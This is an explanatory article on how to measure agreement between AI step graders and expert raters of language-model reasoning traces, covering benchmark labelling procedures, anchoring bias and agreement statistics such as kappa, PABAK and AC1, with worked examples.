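# Measuring how well automated graders agree with experts on reasoning steps

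## Step graders and the studies that check them

A step grader is an AI model that reads a piece of written reasoning and gives a verdict on each step. The reasoning usually comes from a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which works through a problem in writing before it states an answer. The problem given to the language model is called the question, and each written chain of reasoning that answers it is called a trace. A step is any unit of the trace that receives its own verdict. A rater is any person or automated system that labels steps.

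To show that a step grader works, researchers ask one or more experts to label the same steps and report how often the grader's verdicts match theirs. This agreement rate is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because steps are clustered (many come from one trace, and several traces from one question), most steps are usually correct, and few studies have the budget for more than two or three experts.

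A right answer can follow from wrong reasoning, so checking only the final answer takes less work but can miss errors. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians read solutions written by language models. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained an error on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set, which was at the level of mathematical olympiads. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds a practical reason to check steps: when people use a reasoning trace for teaching or debugging, or a system acts on it, a single bad step can do harm even if the answer is right. The guide recommends mechanical checks wherever they exist, such as redoing the arithmetic or running a proof checker. Step graders are for the many remaining cases. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues,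 2026) points out that human evaluation grows more expensive as traces get longer.

In an early DeepMind study, *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared models trained on feedback about each step with models trained only on whether the final answer was right. To measure the reasoning itself, they used the trace error rate, which is the share of problems with a right final answer whose trace contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators found the wrong steps because no program could do so reliably. The training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 traces. The next year, OpenAI released about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 traces for 12,000 questions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues had collected these labels to train a grader in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024).

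### Two kinds of grader and their uses

Lightman's grader was a process reward model. Developers usually build one by attaching a small output layer to a language model and training both on labelled steps (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*). The model reads the question and the trace up to a given step and returns a number, typically between 0 and 1. Whoever runs the study has to choose a threshold that turns this number into a verdict.

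The training labels do not have to come from people. One common method estimates how often traces that continue from a step reach the right answer, and uses that frequency as the step's label. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, list many other automatic methods, including formal verification tools, and *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a grader trained without step labels. A grader trained on how often a step leads to the right answer measures how useful the step is, whereas an expert usually judges whether it is valid. Lee and Hockenmaier treat these as separate criteria, since a model can write an invalid step and still guess the answer. Some of the disagreement between such a grader and an expert therefore arises because they are judging different properties of the step.

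The other kind of grader is a general language model with a prompt, often called an LLM judge or a critic model. In a typical example, *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as the judge, with a prompt that contains the problem, the reasoning so far and one candidate step. The judge classes the step as valid, as having a minor issue, or as invalid, and rates how much progress it makes. Hybrid graders first write a critique of the step and then turn the critique into a score.

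Prompted models have improved relative to specialised graders. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 graders on 1,860 steps from solutions to recent competition problems. It scored each grader by combining its accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that a grader could not do well by approving everything. GPT-5 scored 86 out of 100, and the best of six process reward models scored 60. The weak graders failed mostly by calling nearly every step correct. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for why specialised graders fall behind: models that solve problems better also check them better, and general models improve every few months, while a specialised grader may be built on an older model.

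Both kinds of step grader have three main uses. The first to attract wide attention was choosing among answers. Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions to each problem and used a reward model to pick one. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, against 72.4% for a model trained only on final answers and 69.6% for a majority vote. They scored a whole trace by multiplying its step scores, so ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, instead find the lowest-scoring step and have the model rewrite the trace from there.

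Graders also supply rewards in training. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a sample of 1,000 solutions, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A reward based only on the answer encourages those wrong steps and discourages those correct ones. In the paper's method, a grader matches each item of a marking scheme to a particular step, and the reward goes to that step. The model therefore also learns from the grader's mistakes.

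The third use is evaluation, where the grader does the work of Uesato's annotators and its verdicts become the published result. The three uses need different levels of accuracy. A grader can misjudge many individual steps and still rank solutions usefully, but all its systematic mistakes carry over into an error rate computed from its verdicts.

### Cutting a trace into steps and labelling them

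Reasoning traces have no natural boundaries between steps, and the field has no agreed definition of a step. *TRACES* (2026), a study of long reasoning, finds four ways of dividing traces in the literature: by sentence or smaller unit, by paragraph break (the most common), by special markers or confidence signals produced during writing, and by having a model divide the text. Lightman and colleagues avoided part of this problem by training their model to write one step per line. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that some models broke lines constantly and others hardly ever, so they removed the breaks and had a single language model insert new ones. *StepWiser* (2025) gives rules for this division, including that each chunk should serve one clear purpose and that a new chunk should begin when the purpose changes.

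How a study divides solutions into steps determines how much data it appears to have, because smaller steps produce more rows from the same text without covering more questions. Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps. *TRACES* uses paragraph breaks to divide the output of models that reason at length, and one model averaged 14 steps on grade-school problems and 469 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

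The simplest of the three label schemes in common use marks each step right or wrong. It needs a rule for steps that follow correctly from an earlier mistake, and Pandit and colleagues count such steps as wrong. Under this strict rule, 780 of their 1,860 steps were wrong.

Some studies give raters a middle label for doubtful cases, but its meaning varies. Lightman and colleagues called a step neutral if it was acceptable but did not advance the solution, or if it was ambiguous. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that use search engines and other tools. It labels helpful steps +1, harmful steps −1, and reasonable exploration that makes no clear progress 0. Reducing these labels to two categories requires deciding where the neutral steps go, and that decision can change the measured agreement.

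The last scheme records only the position of the first error, or −1 if there is none. Zheng and colleagues chose it for ProcessBench because steps after an error are hard to judge. If a solver writes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be flawless and still produce a wrong result. Uesato and colleagues also asked for the first major mistake, then labeled all steps before it as correct and all steps from it onward as incorrect.

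That conversion is convenient, but it can overstate how well a grader agrees with an expert. Suppose that in a trace of ten steps the expert puts the first error at step 4 and the grader puts it at step 5. They disagree on the only judgment each had to make, yet after conversion they agree on every step except step 4, or nine out of ten.

### An agreement study as a table

The data from an agreement study fit in a table with one row per step, whatever the scheme. Here are a few invented rows for a study with two experts.

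| Question | Trace | Step | Expert A | Expert B | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | right | right | right |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | right | right | wrong |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | wrong | wrong | right |

The columns on the left are nested. Each step belongs to one trace and each trace to one question, so trace 3 occurs only under question 2. Step numbers repeat across traces, but the first steps of traces 1 and 2 are different text. The columns on the right are crossed with the rows because every rater labels every step, so any two raters can be compared on the same steps.

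*AgentProcessBench* provides a real table with this structure. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks, producing 1,000 traces and 8,509 steps. Models are therefore crossed with tasks, although each trace is nested in one task. Two experts independently labelled every trace.

Other tables have missing entries. Uesato and colleagues used 21 annotators for their training data and had a second person label only a fifth of the traces, so most rows contain one human verdict, and the annotator varies from trace to trace. The grader may need several columns too, because a prompted model can give different answers to the same prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' responses, describes such a design. Every response is rated with every combination of prompt and model, so all three are crossed, while each repeated run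 belongs to one combination and is nested in it.

Many studies are much smaller. In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, one medical student and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini judged the same 355 steps. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compares model judges with three annotators on steps of legal reasoning in human rights cases.

The running example is an invented study, larger than these but just as simple. It has 100 questions, with two traces per question and ten steps per trace, for a total of 200 traces and 2,000 steps. One expert and one grader label every step as right or wrong. Each marks 200 steps as wrong, including 120 that both mark as wrong.

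| | Grader: wrong | Grader: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Expert: right | 80 | 1,720 | 1,800 |
| Total | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |

The grader and the expert agree on 1,840 of 2,000 steps, or 92%. But of the 200 steps the expert called wrong, the grader caught only 120, or 60%. A reader who saw only the first figure would think much better of the grader than one who saw only the second. If the expert is right throughout, the grader accepted 80 wrong steps and rejected 80 correct ones. Researchers often also report kappa, which discounts the agreement that the raters' label frequencies alone would produce.

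The small table also omits the long table's columns for question and trace, so it doesn't show how the 80 missed errors are distributed. They might lie in 80 different traces, or they might make up every step of eight traces, all on questions about one topic that the grader handles badly. The four counts would be the same in both cases, but the grader would probably perform differently on the next hundred questions.

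### The claims a study may have to support

At minimum, an agreement study shows how often a grader agreed with particular experts on the steps they graded. In the invented study, the grader agreed with one expert on 92% of 2,000 steps, and stating that result requires no inference if the labels were recorded correctly.

Readers may want to know whether the grader would also match other experts, whose ratings are not in the table. *Breaking Failure Cascades* reports a kappa of 0.709 for its grader's overall reasoning score and describes this as "substantial agreement with human judgments". Those judgments came from one student. Another student, or a practising physician, might have disagreed about which steps were sound, and ratings from one person cannot show by how much.

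They may also want to know whether the grader would match the experts on new questions. Anyone who plans to use the grader needs to know this, since the steps in the study already have labels. In this case, the table is missing further blocks of rows, each with its own question, traces and steps. The invented study sampled 100 such blocks, and how well its results predict agreement on the next one depends on how much agreement varied between them.

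The most ambitious claim is that the grader can replace an expert. High agreement alone doesn't support this claim, because experts also disagree with one another. If a grader matches one expert on 92% of steps, a second expert might have matched the first on more steps or fewer. Testing the claim requires at least two experts to grade the same steps, and the invented study has only one.

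## How expert labels are made and what they stand for

In the invented study, one expert alone filled in a whole column of the table. For published step benchmarks, developers usually collect several judgments of each trace and release one final verdict per step or per trace, called the reference label. Researchers then score graders against that label. There are at least four ways to produce a reference label, and the same score means something different under each.

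### Four kinds of reference label

The simplest expert label is one person's judgment, made without seeing anyone else's. A grader that scores high against this label reproduces that expert's judgments, including personal habits such as marking down any step that skips a line of algebra. The expert's mistakes also limit the score. If each step is labeled right or wrong and the expert mislabels 5% of them, a grader that makes no mistakes will score 95%.

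A majority vote removes mistakes that only a minority of the experts make. Suppose three experts each mislabel 10% of steps, independently of one another. Two or more of them will be wrong about the same step only 2.8% of the time, so a perfect grader would score about 97% against the majority label, compared with 90% against a single expert. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that all three tend to make, such as accepting a plausible but false theorem. A high score means the grader usually agrees with the majority, though it may agree less often with any one expert.

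Experts can also discuss their disagreements until they settle on a label. The result can be more accurate than a vote, because one person who points out a sign error may persuade two who missed it. But the label may also reflect the view of whoever is most senior or most stubborn. A grader that scores well against these labels matches the verdicts experts reach after discussion, which an expert working alone would not always reach.

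In the last arrangement, a machine proposes the label and an expert accepts or corrects it. In *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, physicians reviewed machine-made error labels, and their corrections counted only if two of three models supported them. A high score is hardest to interpret in this case, because the grader may be agreeing with the expert's judgment or with a machine's label that the expert left unchanged.

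### How four benchmarks labelled their traces

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics and had three of them mark the first error in each solution. If the three disagreed, the researchers added a fourth expert and, if needed, a fifth, until three had given the same answer. They dropped any solution on which no three of the five agreed. About 30% of all solutions were dropped at this stage or failed a later check. A solution could therefore stay in the benchmark even if two of its five experts had given a different answer from the final label.

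The experts found the harder problems difficult even though they only had to check solutions, and they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem themselves. Zheng and colleagues then gave them the reference solutions, but the experts still often disagreed on hard problems. Among the solutions that were kept, the first three experts agreed on 95.9% of the error-free ones at grade-school level, but on 47.8% of the faulty ones in the hardest set. Another 26.6% of those faulty solutions needed a fifth expert.

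In *LSR-Ben*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined voting and discussion to label 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems. Three annotators with bachelor's degrees marked the first error in each solution and explained what was wrong. When they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could either concede or write a rebuttal. In a second round, they read the rebuttals and decided whether to change their labels. The final label required agreement from at least two of the three annotators, and the team discarded solutions that received three different answers. Together with one further exclusion, described below, this removed about 15% of the solutions.

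All three annotators agreed on 72% to 92% of the retained solutions, depending on the subject. Sun and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the rounds of objections. The figures therefore measure agreement after the annotators had read one another's reasons, and don't show how often three people would agree if they worked independently.

AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues' study of tool-using agents, does report how often its experts agreed before discussing their labels. The two experts, who had computer science degrees, agreed on 89.1% of the 8,509 steps, with a kappa of 0.767, and settled the other 930 or so by discussion. They worked separately, but each could see the official solution and the labels from three language models.

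For Hard2Verify, one expert graded each solution and colleagues then reviewed the grading in three rounds. Pandit et al. employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, and the work took over 500 hours. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63. If the 63 minutes cover all three reviews, the total for 200 solutions is 510 hours, and each review took about 21 minutes.

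Reviewers in these rounds started from a colleague's verdict, so their own verdicts were not independent, although Pandit and colleagues call the rounds "independent agreement checks". The reviews probably removed many slips, but they are weaker evidence of how a second expert would have judged the solution without seeing the first verdict.

### What dropping disputed cases does to the score

Discarding disputed solutions makes sense for ranking graders, because labels that experts can't agree on add noise to the comparison. But it is a problem when readers use the score to predict how a grader will perform on new traces, because users can't remove in advance the traces that experts would dispute.

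Suppose a study keeps 85% of its cases, as LSR-Ben did, and a grader matches the experts on 90% of those but would match an expert on only half of the discarded 15%. The grader's agreement on all cases would then be 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.50 = 0.84, or 84%. If the study had discarded 30%, the same two rates would give 78%.

Even the assumed 50% is too high when the label is the position of the first error. If three experts name three different positions, the grader's answer can match at most one of them, so its expected agreement with a randomly chosen expert is at most 33%. In the solutions that ProcessBench dropped for lack of agreement, at most two of the five experts gave the same answer, so the limit is 40%. If 30% of cases are like this, a grader that scores 90% on the rest would reach at most 75% overall.

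Discarding solutions probably also changes the mix of cases. ProcessBench needed extra experts most often for faulty solutions to hard problems, which are the cases where a person would most want a grader's help. Those solutions were presumably also the most likely to be dropped.

ProcessBench and LSR-Ben also exclude any solution with a wrong final answer in which the experts found no error. Unless the answer key is wrong, such a solution must contain a mistake that the experts all missed. Zheng and colleagues put these cases at under 1%, mostly at olympiad level. The check is sensible, but it can't catch errors that experts miss in solutions with a correct final answer, so those labels stay.

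Researchers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the disputed cases, publishing each expert's label, and reporting the grader's agreement separately for disputed and undisputed cases.

### Anchoring on machine suggestions

People who see a proposed answer before forming their own tend to give an answer close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If experts see a machine's label before choosing their own, anchoring can raise the machine's score even though the machine has not improved.

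Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured anchoring with parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Trained students labelled 360 sentences from scratch, with a second student reviewing each one, while others corrected the output of two parsers. One parser matched 82.3% of the labels made from scratch, 89.2% of those made by correcting its own output, and 84.4% of those made by correcting the other parser's output. The two parsers made some of the same mistakes, and students left them uncorrected. When another student compared the two kinds of label without knowing their origin, that student preferred the ones made from scratch between 57% and 64% of the time, so anchoring had also lowered the quality of the labels.

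Suggestions from language models have a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from conversations. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.47 against labels from unaided workers, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false labels. The same GPT-4 output scored 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Shared suggestions can also make annotators agree more with one another, so high agreement between two experts who saw the same suggestions is weak evidence that either would have reached the label alone.

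These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts who check reasoning steps may be better at resisting suggested labels. Even non-experts don't accept every suggestion. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that suggestions raised agreement between students, but the students still corrected many of the wrong ones.

AgentProcessBench is the important case for step graders because its experts saw labels suggested by three models. Fan and colleagues told the experts to verify every step for themselves. As evidence that they did, the paper reports that the final labels matched the models' labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time. This evidence is weak without knowing how often the experts would have matched the models if they hadn't seen the suggestions. Suppose that experts working alone would match a model on 60% of steps, and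 that seeing its labels makes them adopt a quarter of those they would otherwise have rejected. The match rises to 70%, which is inside the reported range, even though the suggestions have changed one label in ten. Using three models also makes the figure harder to interpret, because an expert can't agree with all of them when they disagree with each other, and this limits the match with each model.

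In a small experiment, a model's suggestions clearly influenced real experts' labels too. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, asked four policy specialists to assign topics to paragraphs of interviews, with a model's suggestions for one document and without them for another. Kappa between expert and model averaged 0.439 without suggestions and 0.715 with them. The experts still disagreed with the model on many paragraphs.

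Fan and colleagues also ran a more informative test, in which a separate group of annotators relabelled 100 of the traces without seeing any model's labels. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of steps. They compare this with the 89.1% agreement between the original experts and conclude that the model suggestions probably made the work easier without adding much bias.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, however, because the 89.1% measures agreement between two individual experts, while the relabelling group was compared with final labels that had already been corrected through discussion. If all disagreement between the original experts came from independent mistakes, each expert mislabelled about 6% of steps, and discussion would have caught nearly all of these mistakes. A third expert of the same quality should then match the final labels about 94% of the time.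 By that estimate, the unaided group fell short by ten points rather than five.

The gap could come from anchoring, from more frequent slips among people who had no help (roughly the paper's explanation), or from different habits in the two groups. Counting how often the original label matched the models' suggestion on the steps where the old and new labels differ, about 135 assuming traces of average length, would help show which, but the paper doesn't report that count. The test does put a rough limit on how many labels anchoring could have distorted, since people who never saw the suggestions reproduced 84% of them.

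Fan and colleagues later tested two of the models that had supplied suggestions, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as graders. The parser experiment gives reason to avoid this overlap. There is no obvious sign that it helped the two models, which matched the final labels on 70.1% and 71.4% of steps, while the best grader, a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had supplied no suggestions, matched 81.6%. This comparison does not rule out a benefit, because Gemini may simply be the better grader and may also have gained from mistakes that it shares with the other models.

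An official solution, like machine labels, can bias experts by leading them to distrust a valid but unfamiliar method. The Hard2Verify guidelines warn annotators that the reference solution is only one acceptable approach. These annotators could also consult language models, which might have influenced some labels.

Most of the problem goes away if annotators record their own judgment before they see the model's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of text annotation, used this order. A benchmark that does the same can still use the model to catch oversights, and it keeps a first label, unaffected by the model's output, for measuring agreement.

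### Ambiguous steps and careless experts

When one expert calls a step right and another calls it wrong, the step may be open to two readings, or one expert may have made a mistake. For example, one expert might accept the claim that a second case "follows by a similar argument" while another regards it as a gap, or the first expert might overlook a plain sign error. The two labels are the same in both situations, but clearer guidelines would help with the first kind of disagreement, while the second calls for more care or more experts.

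Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, provide a model that separates such causes. Applied to steps, it treats the label that expert i gives to step j on occasion t as a sum:

Y(i, j, t) = μ(j) + β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

Here μ is the true label, β is the error caused by the step's difficulty or ambiguity, ρ is the expert's lasting tendencies, such as strictness, and σ is the error specific to that occasion, for instance from tiredness. Only σ changes when the same expert labels the same step again, so isolating it requires a second label from each expert, given later and without sight of the first.

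| Expert A, first and second time | Expert B, first and second time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| right, right | wrong, wrong | The experts apply different standards or read the step differently |
| right, wrong | wrong, wrong | Expert A slipped the first time |
| right, wrong | wrong, right | The step is borderline for both |

A single step is weak evidence of whether experts slipped or the step is borderline, because two experts can slip on the same step by chance. Patterns over a few hundred steps are informative, because slips should be scattered, whereas several experts should waver on the same borderline steps.

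Repeat labels in a neighbouring field suggest that annotators often disagree more because they hold stable but different opinions than because they are careless. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point, although that is a generous margin on so short a scale. Yet agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement.

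*VariErr NLI* (2024) uses a cheaper method on a task closer to checking a reasoning step: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators explained their labels and later judged whether each label and explanation was valid. They withdrew 221 of the 1,933 label-explanation pairs (11%), which raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50 but left much of the disagreement in place. This method may miss some mistakes, because people who reread their own explanation have a reason to defend it.

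Discussion has the same problem. An annotator who changes a label after a colleague objects may have noticed a slip or may just have given way, and the final label doesn't show which. The labelling procedures of the four step benchmarks never have an expert label the same step a second time without seeing the first label.

Collecting more labels from the same kind of expert can't reveal a mistake that every expert makes every time. In the formula, μ and β both depend only on the step, so the extra labels can't separate them. Finding such a mistake requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a proof checker or a final answer known to be wrong.

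## Agreement beyond chance when errors are rare

In the invented study, the grader and the expert gave the same verdict on 92% of steps. A grader that approved every step would have matched the expert on 90%, because the expert judged 1,800 of the 2,000 steps to be correct. Raw agreement therefore differs by only two percentage points between this grader, which found 60% of the errors, and one that finds none. Statisticians have proposed several other measures, but their values differ widely on the same data.

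### Five measures for two raters

All five measures use the same four counts. Let a be the number of steps that both raters call wrong, b the number that only the first rater calls wrong, c the number that only the second calls wrong, and d the number that both call right. N is the total number of steps. In the invented study, a = 120, b = c = 80, d = 1,720 and N = 2,000.

Raw agreement is Po = (a + d) / N, or 0.92.

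Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, Po, with the agreement expected if the raters gave their verdicts independently but kept their own label frequencies. The expert and the grader each call 10% of steps wrong. If their verdicts were independent, they would both say "wrong" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of steps and both say "right" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, so the chance agreement, Pe, is 0.82.

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

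The raters agreed 10 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as independent verdicts would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than that.

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) keeps this formula but sets chance agreement at one half, as if both raters tossed coins. The formula then simplifies to 2Po − 1, which gives 0.84. PABAK is therefore raw agreement on a different scale and adds no information.

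The statistician Kilem Gwet developed AC1. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008), he assumes that raters guess on some cases and classify the rest correctly, so only the guesses need a correction. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so he estimates it from how evenly they use the two labels, reasoning that random guesses would split evenly. If π is the average share of steps that the two raters call wrong, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π). Here that is 0.18, and AC1 = (0.92 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.90.

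Specific agreement measures agreement on one label at a time. For steps called wrong, it is 2a / (2a + b + c) = 240 / 400 = 0.60, where a is the number of steps both raters call wrong, and b and c are the numbers that only one or only the other calls wrong. This is the probability that one rater calls a step wrong if the other, picked at random, does. The same calculation for steps called right gives 0.96. The formula is the same as the F1 score used in machine learning. It doesn't correct for chance, so two raters who each called a random 10% of steps wrong would score 0.10.

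| Measure | Formula | Grader in the invented study | Grader that approves every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (a + d) / N | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), Pe from each rater's label frequencies | 0.56 | 0 |
| PABAK | 2Po − 1 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), with Pe = 2π(1 − π) | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Specific agreement on wrong steps | 2a / (2a + b + c) | 0.60 | 0 |

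Only kappa and specific agreement clearly separate the two graders. AC1 differs by about 0.01.

Kappa is always zero when one rater uses a single label and the other uses both. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media comments about harm from AI, in which two annotators checked samples that were mostly correct. The paper treats the zero as an artefact and relies on AC1 and raw agreement. A sample in which one annotator marked no errors can't show that the two would recognise the same errors, although the zero doesn't show that either annotator was careless or mistaken.

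### How kappa changes with the share of wrong steps

The hypothetical grader flags 60% of the steps the expert calls wrong (its hit rate) and 4.4% of the steps the expert calls right (its false-alarm rate). Suppose both rates stay the same when the grader is used on easier or harder material.

| Steps the expert calls wrong | Raw agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Specific agreement on wrong steps |
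|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Kappa nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom row, while PABAK and AC1 fall by more than a quarter. A researcher comparing the grader's results on easy and hard problems would conclude from kappa that it did better on the hard ones and from AC1 that it did worse, although its hit rate and false-alarm rate were the same on both.

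The low kappa in the top row reflects a problem that a user would notice. In 2,000 steps with 40 errors, the grader catches 24 errors but also rejects about 87 correct steps, so nearly four in five of its rejections are wrong. With 800 errors, it would catch 480 and reject about 53 correct steps, so nine in ten rejections would be right.

As errors become more common, this grader's kappa rises to a peak of about 0.61 when a quarter of the steps are wrong, then falls to 0.44 when 70% are.

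Because of this dependence, raw percentage agreement is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often each rater used each label. In *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests language models on altered versions of familiar puzzles, three people marked errors in reasoning steps. Pairs of raters agreed on 89% to 93% of cases, with an average of 90.7%, which the paper calls high consistency. That average would correspond to a kappa of 0.81 if each rater had marked errors in half the cases, but only 0.02 if each had marked errors in 5% of them.

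### Three experts and 25 traces

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) shows how far the measures can diverge on real data. A language model annotated the traces of AI agents carrying out scientific tasks. It marked units of reasoning, such as hypotheses, tests and pieces of evidence, as nodes and the links between them as edges. Three experts then reviewed the annotations of 25 traces and judged whether each node and edge was correct. They were judging the annotations rather than the agents' science, so a trace full of bad science could still have perfect annotations.

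The experts agreed with one another on 92.6% of these judgments. PABAK was 0.853, but kappa was 0.067. The paper attributes the low kappa to the large majority of "correct" verdicts. It prefers PABAK, which it says "confirms that observed disagreements are rare".

The paper doesn't print the four counts for each pair of experts, but readers can infer them from its percentages. For nodes, the first expert accepted 92.8% of 543, so rejected about 39. The second accepted 99.3% of 542, so rejected about 4. The two agreed on 92.1% of the 542 nodes both judged, which leaves about 43 disagreements. That equals their combined rejections (39 + 4), so they apparently never rejected the same node.

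| | Expert 2 rejected | Expert 2 accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 rejected | 0 | 39 | 39 |
| Expert 1 accepted | 4 | 499 | 503 |
| Total | 4 | 538 | 542 |

This table is inferred, but it reproduces the pair's published kappa of −0.014 and PABAK of 0.841. With these counts, specific agreement on rejected nodes is zero, and AC1 would be 0.91.

Disagreements were rare, as the paper claims, but they had to be, because both experts accepted nearly everything. Only the 43 nodes that one of them rejected help show whether they agree on what counts as an annotation error. The experts rejected none of the same nodes, which is about what we would expect if their rejections were unrelated, since the average overlap would then be 0.3 nodes. This doesn't prove that their standards differ, because the second expert rejected only four nodes. Even if the first expert had an even chance of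 rejecting each of those four, there would be about a 6% chance of rejecting none of them.

The same arithmetic suggests that the third expert rejected three nodes, and that the first expert rejected those three and 23 others. Kappa for that pair was 0.197. On edges, the first expert rejected about 43 and the third about 14, with eight in common, so specific agreement on rejected edges was 0.28. The second expert apparently never rejected a node or edge that either of the others rejected.

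Ríos-García and colleagues also report that the experts agreed with the language model more often (95.7%) than with one another (92.6%). They take this as a sign that the model performs within the range of expert judgment. But an expert "agreed" with the model by accepting its annotation, so one who accepted everything would have scored 100%. And when two experts reject different items, each disagrees with the model only on the items they rejected themselves, but they disagree with each other on all the items that either rejected. The comparison would therefore favour the model whether or not the rejections were justified.

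The study gives fair evidence that experts find most of the annotations acceptable. Even the strictest of the three accepted 92.8% of nodes and 87.1% of edges, although all of them saw the machine's annotation before judging it and may have anchored on it. The study gives little evidence that a second expert would confirm any particular error the first one found.

### Whether a low kappa is a fault in the measure

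Critics of kappa regard results like these as a defect in the formula. In an example from Gwet, two raters check 125 people for a trait. Both find it in 118 people, they disagree about seven, and they never agree that it is absent. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that pools the two raters' label frequencies, is −0.03. Gwet considers this contrary to intuition.

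Gwet also has a more general argument. If each of two raters recognises a trait's presence as accurately as its absence, the probability that they agree depends only on their skill. Their kappa, however, falls to zero as the trait becomes very rare or nearly universal. On this view, kappa is a poor measure of raters because it can fall to zero for skilled raters depending on the cases they see.

Many recent studies of language models accept this criticism. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which extracts legal reasoning from court decisions, argues that when nearly all ratings are high, kappa "measures the rarity of disagreement rather than its substance". *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses validation sets that are skewed by design, so it leaves kappa out of its main results and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead.

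Defenders of kappa think that it is a valid measure of something else. Kraemer (1979), in *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability*, treats it as a measure of how well a single verdict tells the members of a particular population apart, much like the reliability coefficients that psychologists use for test scores. Suppose a diagnosis is right for 95% of people with a disease and 95% of people without it. Kappa between two such diagnoses is 0.81 if half the population is ill, but 0.45 if 5% are ill. Kraemer comments that few medical procedures are more accurate than this, so 0.45 may be close to the best achievable in that population. The lower kappa still reflects a real difficulty, because only half of the people with a positive diagnosis would have the disease.

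Vanbelle (2017), in *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data*, also prefers kappa because raw agreement can stay high when a category is rare, even if raters cannot tell cases apart. The most direct criticism of AC1, an alternative to kappa, comes from Vach and Gerke (2023) in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They show that AC1's correction term, 2π(1 − π), is the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which shrinks as one label becomes rarer. Two raters who each say "yes" to a random 90% of cases will agree on 82% of them, and their AC1 will be 0.78. Even if they disagree as often as those frequencies allow, AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

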